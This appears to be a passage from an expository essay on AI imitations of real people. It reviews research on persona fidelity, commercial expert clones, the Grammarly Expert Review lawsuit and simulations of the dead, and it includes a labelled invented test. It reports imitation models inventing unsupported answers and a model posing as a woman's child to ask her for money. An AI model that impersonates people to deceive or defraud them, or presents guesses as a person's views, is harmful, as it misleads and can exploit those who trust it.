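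## Can a person's ignorance and inconsistency be put back?

Margaret's columns don't mention her doubts about the footbridge, so a model can't learn about them from the columns. If she ever complained about the bridge in a message to her brother, the model's developer could add her messages to the training data. The imitation could still explain how to treat black spot on roses, though, and removing that knowledge requires a different method.

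### Adding private messages

In *IMPersona*, a group at Princeton used private message histories to imitate 12 people. The 114 judges knew the people being imitated, and ranged from acquaintances to close family. After each chat, the judge said whether they had been talking to the person or an AI. Every system in the table could also look up summaries of past events from the messages.

| Who was replying | Chats in which the judge thought it was the person |
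|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 5% |
| o1, prompted | 13% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 500 examples | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on 4,000 examples | 35% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned on the full history | 44% |
| The real person | 71% |

A small fine-tuned model did better than much stronger prompted ones, which wrote overly polished and enthusiastic replies. But the prompted models saw only one sample of 15 to 38 messages from the person's chat, so they also had much less of the person's writing to copy. The summaries of past events helped little overall. Without them, the model trained on the full history still passed 42 percent of the time. With the summaries, its answers to personal questions were more convincing, but it sometimes brought up a memory that didn't fit the conversation.

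The fine-tuned models also changed the subject or their opinion abruptly. The researchers suspect this is because people's real messages respond to events that don't appear in the chat. If a friend's food arrives halfway through a chat about politics, the model learns only that people suddenly start talking about food. This makes an imitation less coherent without reproducing the person's own incoherence.

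Old messages can cause a similar problem. Guo and colleagues found that their imitation's wording became more like the volunteer's as they added messages, up to about eight years' worth, but the likeness then levelled off and fell slightly. They suspect that the oldest messages were out of date. If a person changed her mind in year three, a model with access to messages from before and after may switch between her old and new views in a single afternoon.

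Researchers also filter private archives. Guo and colleagues removed repetitive replies that carried little information. In the study by Wellyanto and colleagues, the lead author removed sensitive conversations, and *IMPersona* left out messages from anyone who hadn't consented. For the Telegram part of their test, Du and colleagues dropped messages of fewer than five tokens and kept only the most informative tenth of the rest. There are good reasons for all of this, but filtering out short or uninformative messages can also remove replies like "dunno", in which people admit that they don't know something.

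### Teaching a character to be baffled

In *Character-LLM*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2023) made an early attempt to hide what a model knows but its character wouldn't. They fine-tuned separate copies of LLaMA 7B, a small model of the time, to play nine characters, including Beethoven, Cleopatra and Lord Voldemort. They trained each copy on between 1,400 and 2,200 scenes that GPT-3.5 had written, based mainly on Wikipedia articles. Fewer than 100 of these were "protective scenes", in which someone keeps asking about things the character couldn't know and the character responds with confusion.

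The researchers then asked each imitation of Beethoven how to write a quicksort, a standard sorting method, in the programming language Python. A copy trained without protective scenes explained how to divide the list in two. The copy trained with them said that it didn't understand the question. ChatGPT, which had only been prompted to play Beethoven, said that it was unfamiliar with Python and then compared sorting to arranging notes.

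The evidence is mostly examples like this and scores from GPT-3.5 acting as judge. Beethoven's ignorance of Python is also an easy case, because everyone knows he never saw a computer. To write protective scenes for Margaret, a builder would first have to find out that she knows nothing about black spot. It would also be wrong to portray her as completely baffled, since she has heard of roses and may half-remember a theory about soapy water.

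A character can also deny knowing something while the model's knowledge still affects the character's answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, tested this with obscure real things, such as psyllium husk, and invented counterparts with similar names, such as "Psyllyer humb". They wrote in the prompt that the character had never heard of the item. In 96 direct questions to each of two models, the characters never claimed to know a real item. But when five models rated items from 1 to 7 as these characters, they rated real items with good reputations 0.32 points higher than their invented counterparts, and household chemicals with documented hazards 0.57 points lower.

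These effects are small compared with those for characters described as experts, who rated the good items at least 2.8 points above the bad ones. Some of the difference may come from how the names sound, since the invented names didn't match the real ones perfectly. Lee and colleagues tested an instruction in a prompt, and training on protective scenes might work better. Still, an imitation of Margaret could follow the instruction and truthfully say that she had never heard of a cleaning product, then advise a reader against buying it.

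### Learning from real mistakes

A model can also learn what people get wrong by training on records of their mistakes. In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) imitated 30 chess players, 15 people learning to write English and 15 mathematics students. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the pooled records of 100 to 200 people in each subject to teach it common errors. Then they trained a separate copy on each individual's records, about 1,000 per person in chess but only 73 in English.

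They scored how well each imitation matched the student's own responses and how often it gave the correct response after a tutor helped. A perfect score is 1.

| | Match with the student, GPT-5.4 | Match with the student, StudentSim | Correct after help, GPT-5.4 | Correct after help, StudentSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| English | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| Mathematics | 0.61 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.92 |

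The gain in chess is large partly because GPT-5.4 predicts people's moves poorly. Maia-2, which predicts moves from a player's rating, scored 0.45. In English and mathematics, where each student left few records, the imitations matched the students only slightly better than GPT-5.4 did.

The scores for accepting help don't measure how closely an imitation matches the student, because it gets credit for switching to the right answer even if the real student would have stuck with the wrong one. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the tutor's advice, so there was no record of how the real student would have reacted to it. Do and colleagues found that simulated pupils give up their errors too easily, and this training rewards this. The training restores some of a student's mistakes but may make them easier to correct than they really are.

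### A supervisor that chooses the reply

Base models write more like people than post-trained models do, but they sometimes drift off topic or lose track of what the speaker wanted. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) combined the two in a "tandem" design, where a base model writes several possible replies and a post-trained model picks one. The post-trained model can't change any of the words, so its own style shouldn't appear in the reply.

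They tested this part of the idea on Reddit threads, chats with AI systems, and dialogues about tasks such as booking a restaurant. In the Reddit threads and AI chats, the tandem's messages were about as close to people's as the base models' were. In the task dialogues, they measured how far the order of requests, answers and so on differed from the order in people's conversations, with 0 meaning identical. For sequences of three turns, the tandem scored 0.28, base models about 0.33, and post-trained models 0.32 to 0.39. So the supervisor made the flow of conversation more like people's without making the replies sound like an assistant's.

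These tests did not measure what the simulated speakers knew. Kang and colleagues only propose that the supervisor could also estimate the probability that someone with the character's background would know a given fact or method, and accept replies that use it at that rate. If it rejected a reply, the base model would try again with an instruction not to use that knowledge. For example, if the supervisor estimated that 30 percent of people like Margaret could treat black spot, it would let her do so 30 percent of the time.

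They say they are exploring this but report no results. Whether it works would depend largely on the supervisor's estimates, and the simulated fifth-graders suggest that language models are bad at estimating what people find hard.

### Random variation and lasting quirks

Raising the temperature makes an imitation less predictable, but it doesn't bring back the person's own oddities. Suppose Joan and Ruth are both 71, retired engineers from the same town who vote for the same party. The council is planning ten building projects, and 80 percent of people with their profile support each one. Joan supports all but the library and the bypass, while Ruth supports all but the swimming pool and the bus station. Both have held these views for years, and making the imitation's answers more random wouldn't reliably reproduce either set.

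At a temperature near zero, a model with only the profile supports all ten projects for both women, and so agrees with each of them on eight. At a temperature of 1, it opposes each project 20 percent of the time. It then makes two objections on average, as many as each woman has, but to random projects. Its expected agreement with Joan falls to 8 × 0.8 + 2 × 0.2 = 6.8 projects. If the tester asks again, the model will probably object to different projects, while Joan will still oppose the library.

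The higher temperature would suit a pollster simulating a thousand women like Joan and Ruth, because a fifth of the answers would oppose each project, as in reality. But it makes each simulated woman less realistic. Asking a model the same question again usually adds only a little variation, and none of it carries information about Joan.

*The Situated Identity Test* (He and Yu, 2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose several people share a profile, and no answer to a question is right for more than one of them. A model given only the profile has the same spread of answers whichever person it is imitating. Its chances of being right for each person therefore add up to at most 1, so with two people it is right at most half the time on average. Changing the temperature changes the spread of answers but can't raise this limit.

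Information about an individual can restore that person's ignorance and inconsistency. Researchers He and Yu invented pairs of people with the same profile, such as two software engineers from Montana, one of whom had lived in Kyoto while the other had never been to Asia. In a pilot with two pairs, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 scored 0 percent at telling the two lives apart when given only the profile. They scored 87.5 to 100 percent with systems that drew on each person's history. However, the information has to be relevant to the question, and over 500 survey answers did little to improve the Columbia twins' accuracy.

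A chess position from Yang and colleagues shows how imitations can preserve lasting differences between individuals. Three real players chose three different moves. Maia-2 predicted the same move for all of them, GPT-5.4 got all three wrong, and the individually trained copies got all three right. The researchers picked this example, and the copies are right only about half the time overall. But the copies ran at a temperature of zero, which removes randomness, so their different moves came from what each had learned about its player.

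The proposed tandem supervisor would face the same problem. If it made a new draw in every conversation, Margaret might know how to treat black spot on Tuesday and have no idea on Wednesday. The system would need to store each result and reuse it. Kang and colleagues make a similar point about traits that a model invents. Two runs from the same short profile can produce two different people, so they recommend adding each new trait to the prompt to preserve one of them. This gives an imitation lasting quirks, but the model invented them rather than taking them from a real person.

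### When the record says nothing

If nothing in the corpus helps answer a question, the imitation can decline to answer or label its answer as a guess. The right response depends on why the information is missing. Margaret would say "I don't know" if someone asked about black spot. But that reply would be false if someone asked about her first employer, whom she remembers well but never wrote about. To answer honestly, the imitation has to step out of character and say, for instance, that her columns don't mention him.

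The test by He and Yu includes both kinds of reply. In one mode, the imitation must decline to answer questions about anything the character never learned. In another, it may answer if it says that the information comes from the underlying assistant rather than the character. For each invented person, He and Yu also specify which parts of the record are complete, such as the pets in a household in 2021. A missing fact counts as false only in those parts. Nobody could draw up such a list for Margaret, so a system imitating her would often have to guess whether she didn't know something or had never mentioned it.

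The simplest approach is to instruct the model not to make things up about the person. *AI YOU Town* (2026), a design for a world of digital twins, gives the model an approved summary of the person and tells it not to claim expertise or experiences beyond what it has been given. Wellyanto and colleagues told their system not to invent biographical details. They found few invented details in the chats, but the system also rarely used the details it had. One friend thought it strange that he couldn't get a direct answer to a question.

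Systems can reliably decline to answer when they only have to check whether a document exists. *MuninAI* (2026) describes a research assistant that searches a group's collection of papers. When asked about 100 papers that weren't in the collection, it correctly said they were missing 98 percent of the time with one model and every time with another. Opinions are harder to check for, because Margaret's columns on the footbridge may imply something about the old railway bridge, and the system would have to decide whether that was enough to answer from.

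Asking a model to play someone may also make it less willing to decline to answer. Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, questioned Claude Sonnet 5 on 20 obscure positions that four experts had taken. The model never attributed a wrong position to an expert when it had no character to play. It made this error in 1 to 3 answers, depending on the grader, when given a one-line instruction to answer as the expert, and in 3 or 4 when given a profile written from its own memory. These differences are small enough to be chance, although all four graders found the same pattern. The model made no such errors with a profile compiled from the experts' own work. But Kassis had taken the questions from the same material, so this doesn't show how the model would behave when a profile lacks the answer.

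### Who would want the faithful version?

A faithful imitation of Margaret would get three dates in ten wrong, contradict herself about the footbridge and call some of her readers idiots. Someone who wants to know when the viaduct opened would be better off with the idealised version. The owner of an email assistant probably doesn't want it to forget attachments as often as he does. Shao and colleagues also point out that making a character vivid can conflict with making it harmless, since a convincing Machiavelli might manipulate people.

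People who train teachers or test chatbots need simulated people with realistic faults. A trainee learns little from a pupil who understands everything, and a booking system needs testing on customers who forget to mention their children. Yang and colleagues used their simulated chess student to train a tutor, rewarding advice that led the student to a better move. Experienced players judged 90.5 percent of this tutor's responses free of misleading errors, compared with 71.6 percent for a tutor trained with GPT-5.4 as the student. However, only the first tutor was penalised for misdescribing the board, so the change of student may explain only part of the difference.

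That student was based on the pooled records, not on any one player. For most such purposes, typical mistakes are enough. Only someone interested in Margaret herself, such as a biographer or her brother after her death, would want her particular mistakes.

Fraudsters would also want imitations that reproduce a person's flaws. In *IMPersona*, a model playing a woman's child told her about a car accident and asked her for money. Wellyanto and colleagues suggest that the flaws that let friends recognise an imitation may be useful, because they make it harder to impersonate someone secretly. An imitation that reproduced Margaret's mistakes would be better company for her brother, but he would also be more likely to send money if a fraudster used it to ask him for some.

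## How far can a simulated person be trusted?

After Margaret's death, her brother could ask an imitation of her what she wrote about the viaduct. He could also ask what she would have said about the cycle bridge the council has just announced, whether she secretly wanted the footbridge gone, or whether he should worry about the crack in his garden wall. The imitation would answer all four in the same assured voice, but he would need different evidence before believing each answer.

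| Question | Evidence that would justify trust |
|---|---|
| What did she write? | The passage itself, with its date |
| What would she say about something new? | Correct predictions of statements that the builder withheld |
| What would she do, or privately think? | Correct predictions of her real choices and private remarks |
| Is the advice good? | Results, or the opinion of someone qualified to judge it |

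### What the person wrote

If the imitation says that Margaret called the viaduct a masterpiece in 1994, the software can display the column next to the answer for her brother to read, so he hardly has to trust the model. Trusting the imitation is harder when no such column exists.

Kaate, Salminen and colleagues (2025), in *You Always Get an Answer*, tested what people do in that situation. They used a language model to create two characters, Linda and Mark, from a survey of about 10,000 Americans on their attitudes to AI. Each character represented a group of similar respondents, not one person. The 54 participants, mostly researchers and engineers, had to find out seven things about a character by chatting with it. One was how the character felt about using generative AI to write social media posts. The survey had not covered this, so the correct response was "no answer".

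In 28 of the 54 cases, the system gave a plausible answer anyway, and 16 of those 28 participants got the question wrong, compared with only one of the other 26. The invented answers often contained real figures about a related subject. One participant was told that 72 percent of Linda's group wanted social media companies to put accuracy first when looking for false information, which is irrelevant to who should write the posts.

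Warnings that the system had no data on the subject seemed to help. Of the 39 participants who got one, 6 answered wrongly, compared with 11 of the 15 who didn't. Kaate and colleagues did not choose who got the warning, so other differences between the conversations may explain part of the gap. In 14 cases the system gave a plausible answer along with the warning. The participants also had an advantage over most users, because "no answer" was one of their five options.

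Sensay, a start-up, plans to make imitations of departing employees for their former colleagues to consult, according to The Straits Times' *Sorry, I'm not available. Talk to my AI double* (2026). Such an imitation could be very useful for finding things the employee wrote down. But a company that loses an experienced engineer is probably most worried about losing what she never wrote down, and the model is likely to guess when asked about that.

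Accurate quotation is also weak evidence of how well an imitation will handle new subjects. It shows that the search works, but on a new subject the model has to generalise from what the person said about other subjects.

### What they would say about something new

Most experts on Dennett's work misjudged what he would say about robots. To find out how often an imitation misjudges what its subject would say, a builder has to withhold some of the person's statements and test whether the imitation can predict them. Asking the public whether it sounds right isn't a reliable test, since British viewers rated imitations of public figures as more authentic than the figures themselves.

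The correlation of about 0.2 between the Columbia twins and their originals comes from predictions of this general kind. The square of 0.2 is 0.04, so the twins' answers account for about 4 percent of the variance between people on a typical question.

Suppose people rate a proposal from 1 to 7, and the standard deviation of their ratings is 1.5 points. Someone who guesses the average rating for everybody will typically be wrong by about 1.5 points. Someone who makes the best possible use of the twins' answers will typically be wrong by:

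1.5 × √(1 − 0.04) = 1.47 points

If the ratings follow a bell curve, the twins will put two randomly chosen people in the right order about 56 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance.

That can still be useful if you deal with thousands of people. If a charity writes to the 10 percent of its supporters whose twins are keenest on a project, those people will be, on average, about half a point keener than its typical supporter. But Margaret's brother wants to know about only one person, and 56 percent is nearly useless to him.

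Muller and Seaborn, in *Stepford Twins and Potemkin Engineering* (2025), object to any use of simulated people in product design. They argue that designers who invent their own users will get docile ones who seldom surprise them, and will learn only what they put in. This is a fair objection to characters that designers make up from a few assumptions. But it understates the problem with imitations of real people, because a model also adds traits that weren't in the profile, such as the Columbia twins' unusual trust in others. A designer could easily mistake these additions for discoveries about customers.

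### What they would do or privately think

Jeremy Allaire, chief executive of the digital currency company Circle, used Claude to build an imitation of himself from podcast interviews, public writing and internal communications. He intended it to help him write drafts. He was so impressed by how well it captured his thinking that he opened it to his more than 1,000 employees. They can now try out ideas on it before bringing them to him.

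Allaire can judge well whether a draft sounds like him. But an employee with a proposal wants to know whether he will approve it, which depends on things like the budget and what else he has been told that week. The interviews Park and colleagues used helped predict people's survey answers but not their choices with real money, and a chief executive's podcast interviews could easily have the same limitation.

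Circle could check the imitation's accuracy by comparing its response to each proposal with Allaire's decision. But if the response is negative, the employee may drop the idea, and nobody will find out whether Allaire would have liked it. The company would notice when the imitation's responses were too positive, but seldom when they were too negative. To avoid this, some employees would have to take their ideas to Allaire regardless of the imitation's response.

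Sarah Baldeo, a cognitive neuroscientist who spent a year travelling for work, made an imitation of herself so that her 15-year-old son could ask it for advice. She gave it screenshots of their text messages and documents setting out her values and the family's rules (Landymore, 2026, *Mom Who Travels For Work Builds AI Clone of Herself*). Her son asked it how to persuade her to let him hang out at a coffee shop in Chicago, and its answer began "Your mom very much values new experiences". Baldeo told *Business Insider* that she first felt she had been "manipulated by my own reasoning", though she also thought it was clever of him.

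The story is weak evidence that the imitation understood her. Many parents like to think they value new experiences, so a chatbot with no information about Baldeo might have suggested the same approach. Her messages to her son show how she talks to him, but not what she says about him to a friend. If the imitation really could predict her, it would help anyone who wanted something from her, including people with worse intentions than her son's.

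### Whether the advice is good

An imitation that predicted a person's decisions perfectly would also predict the bad ones. A faithful imitation of someone who was bad with money would give bad financial advice.

Experts have started to sell or lend out imitations of themselves. The podcaster Lenny Rachitsky has one called Lennybot, which has about 100 conversations a day. When the journalist Sarah Kessler asked it about launching a peanut brittle company for children, its answer identified the children's parents as the real customers. Greg Buzek, who runs a retail and hospitality research firm, charges US$30 a month for conversations with his. The executive coach Alisa Cohn refers people to hers if they can't afford her fee.

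The peanut brittle advice is sensible, but a general chatbot could probably have given it too, and a customer can't tell from one good answer whether it draws on Rachitsky's views. This matters because customers pay for the expert's name and rely on it when they can't check an answer themselves. They can most easily check answers about common business problems, which a general model handles well anyway. It's harder for them to check, for example, how a particular supermarket chain treats its suppliers, and the model may have no information about this unless Buzek wrote about it.

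The risk is lower when people use imitations for practice. Harvard Business School lets students in an online course rehearse their pitches to AI versions of its professors before they face a real investor. Lou Shipley, a senior lecturer there, also tried offering his AI double for student meetings, but the students wanted to meet him. Some may have wanted more than information, such as a teacher who would remember them.

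A feature of the writing program Grammarly produced imitations that failed in different ways. In August 2025 its owner, Superhuman, launched Expert Review, which gave paying customers comments on their drafts under the names of well-known writers. The technology journalist Casey Newton, one of the "experts", tried it in March 2026 and described the results in *Grammarly turned me into an AI editor against my will*. An imitation of the investigative reporter John Carreyrou suggested opening an article with sensory details, such as a chant echoing off glass towers. Newton thought the advice was fine but too bland to need Carreyrou's name. An imitation of the journalist Kara Swisher gave advice that was nothing like the blunt and funny suggestions she has often given Newton.

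An imitation of the reporter Julia Angwin did worse. According to the Authors Guild's *Authors Are Suing Grammarly*, it suggested adding an anecdote about a fictional person. Angwin called this "a deception that could end my career as a journalist", though it can be good advice for a novelist or an advertising copywriter.

### Speaking for the dead

A living expert can disown bad advice given by a simulation, but a dead person can't disown anything said in their name. In 2025, an Arizona court watched an AI video of Christopher Pelkey, whom another driver had shot dead in 2021. In the video, shown at the driver's sentencing, a likeness of Pelkey spoke in his voice and forgave his killer, using words written by his sister, Stacey Wales.

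So the software supplied a face and a voice, but no opinions. The evidence that Pelkey would have forgiven the man was Wales's knowledge of her brother. Anyone who doubted it could ask her why she thought so, but if a chatbot had come up with the statement, there would have been nobody to ask. Even so, the video made her belief look like his own statement. If Wales had read the same words aloud, everyone would have heard a sister saying what she thought her brother would feel. The judge said he felt the forgiveness was genuine.

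Other imitations of the dead were not made by relatives. After 14-year-old Sewell Setzer took his own life, several chatbots imitating him appeared on Character.AI, the service where he had become infatuated with an AI character. Fortune (2025) quotes his family's lawyers as saying that the bots used his picture, tried to imitate his personality and offered calls in his voice. The company agreed that the bots broke its rules and said it was removing them. His mother's lawyer, Meetali Jain, recalls in the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Misaligned* (2026) that his mother phoned her when she found out about them.

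Mourners who choose to talk to an imitation may not need it to be accurate. If Margaret's brother only wants to hear her grumble about the council again, he loses little when the imitation gets a detail wrong. Accuracy matters much more if he asks whether she ever forgave him for selling their parents' house. The model will probably give a kind answer, and because the question is about her private thoughts, nobody alive can correct it.

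Someone talking to a simulation of a dead person may not know that the person has died. *Mother Reportedly Doesn't Know Her Son Died*, from AInauten, summarises a Futurism report about a family who hid a man's death from his mother by having her talk to an AI version of him. The account gives few details. If the story is true, a more accurate imitation would have made things worse, because the mother was relying on it to know whether her son was alive.

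### The case for an improved self

Some people would prefer an imitation that is better than they are. *Guardian Angels* (2026), by the essayist Gwern Branwen, proposes training a model on everything a person has written and having it act for that person. The model should share its owner's values and preferences but produce higher-quality work, so that the owner reads a good result and thinks "that is what I would have said—but better". Branwen writes less than one good essay a month and would like one to three a day. The essays might also improve, because a model could do research that Branwen lacks the patience for.

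This idea is attractive, and people already accept something like it from editors. For Branwen, a person consists of personality, values and preferences rather than particular memories, so an imitation could draw on more knowledge than its owner has and still be the same person. The model would also keep sending its owner questions when it was uncertain and update on the answers, which a model trained only on old columns can't do.

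Branwen's simulation is still a proposal. Branwen finds current chatbots bad at this kind of imitation, and thinks that GPT-3 captured "Gwern" better in 2020 than the far more capable GPT-5.5 Pro does now. Branwen plans to start with a smaller model trained on chat logs, essays and comments, and to test how well it predicts recent comments left out of the training.

That test is more demanding than the owner's approval. Dennett said he would sign on to a few of the machine's best answers, but he hadn't given those answers himself. People can agree with a well-written paragraph that they would never have thought of, and might have agreed with its opposite if that had been equally well written. Approval therefore shows that the owner is now willing to endorse the words, but not that the model predicted what the owner already thought.

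What the model improves also matters. Margaret would probably be grateful if it corrected the date of the viaduct. But if it makes her mixed feelings about the footbridge more consistent, it has changed her opinion, and only she can say whether that is an improvement.

### Credit, blame and consent

If Branwen reads an essay and publishes it, Branwen is responsible for it, whoever wrote it. An imitation that talks to people directly is different, because nobody approves its words first. Suppose an imitation of Margaret tells a farmer that his private footbridge, which Margaret has never seen, will hold a tractor, and the bridge collapses. Margaret would deserve some of the blame if she had set up the imitation and encouraged farmers to use it. The farmer might blame her even if a company had done so without asking her, though she would then deserve none.

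Angwin made this argument when she sued Superhuman on 11 March 2026, on behalf of the hundreds of people whose names Expert Review had used. The complaint, *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc.* (2026), says that a customer who followed the advice and got a bad grade could blame her, although she had nothing to do with the advice. People can also get credit for advice they didn't give, as when an imitation of Margaret gives excellent advice on roses and she gets a reputation as a gardener.

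Superhuman stated in its small print that the names implied no affiliation or endorsement. The company first offered to remove experts who emailed to opt out, and then withdrew the tool. The lawsuit relies on the right of publicity, which protects people against others using their identity for profit. Schneider (2026) explains in *Grammarly Suit Flags Right Of Publicity As Key AI Issue* that a copyright claim depends on whether a company copied someone's work, whereas a publicity claim depends on whether it used someone's name, likeness, voice or reputation. Superhuman would therefore have needed Angwin's permission even if every comment had been exactly what she would have said.

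The section of New York law she cites requires written consent but covers only living people, and Expert Review also used the names of dead people, including the astronomer Carl Sagan. Newton points out that any ordinary chatbot will edit a draft "the way Casey Newton would" if a user asks, without his permission or any payment to him. He thinks selling this as a feature is worse, though less so than he would like.

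Other companies do ask for permission. A PC Gamer writer says GPTZero, another AI company, offered US$2,000 for help creating a template of a game reviewer (*First Grammarly cloned me without permission*). Permission and payment settle some of the ethical questions but don't make the advice any better. GPTZero's templates run on GPT-4.1, so much of what a paid expert's template produces will still come from the general model.

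### A practical test

Suppose Margaret is still alive and agrees to help her brother test how far he could trust an imitation of her. The test has five parts.

1. Before anyone builds the imitation, her brother puts aside some of her private letters and messages, and makes sure that no summary given to the model draws on them. He then asks the imitation for the opinions they contain.
2. He asks factual questions that Margaret got wrong. The imitation scores only if it makes the same mistake, such as crediting the viaduct to the same wrong man.
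3. He asks about subjects that appear nowhere in the corpus, and notes whether the imitation declines to answer or labels its reply as a guess. Margaret answers too, so that he can separate what she doesn't know from what she never wrote down.
4. He rewords the opinion questions and asks them again in new conversations. Margaret also gets both versions, because she will change some of her answers.
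5. He puts the questions about opinions and facts to the same model with no information about her.

Here are some invented results.

| | Margaret, when asked again | Imitation | Same model without her data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withheld opinions matched, out of 40 | 32 | 22 | 19 |
| Her mistakes repeated, out of 20 | 15 | 2 | 0 |
| Missing subjects where it declined or labelled a guess, out of 20 | – | 8 | – |
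| Opinions unchanged after rewording, out of 40 | 33 | 27 | – |

The imitation matched 22 of her 40 private opinions, but the model matched 19 without knowing anything about her. She matched only 32 herself, so her data closed 3 of the 13 opinions separating the model from her own score. A company selling the imitation could still truthfully advertise that it matched 55 percent of her private opinions.

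Even those 3 points could be luck. Suppose the imitation got 6 opinions right that the plain model got wrong, and got 3 wrong that the plain model got right. Nine coin tosses would split at least that unevenly about half the time. With 400 questions and the same proportions, luck would be a very unlikely explanation, so a useful test needs far more questions than most families would be willing to answer.

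The imitation of Margaret repeated only 2 of her 20 mistakes, so her brother should expect it to be better informed than she was. Its answers also changed more than hers did when he reworded the questions, which is a good reason to ask anything important several times. On 12 of the 20 missing subjects, it made something up without indicating that it had.

Private letters are closer to her private thoughts than a column is, but they only show what she told the people she wrote to. To learn what she would do, he would need a record of her real choices, such as which petitions she signed and which appeals she gave money to. The test doesn't cover the crack in his garden wall, so he should show that to a builder.

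If he waits until she has died, he can still run most of the test, but only against what she left behind, so he would have to set aside some of her letters before giving the rest to the model.
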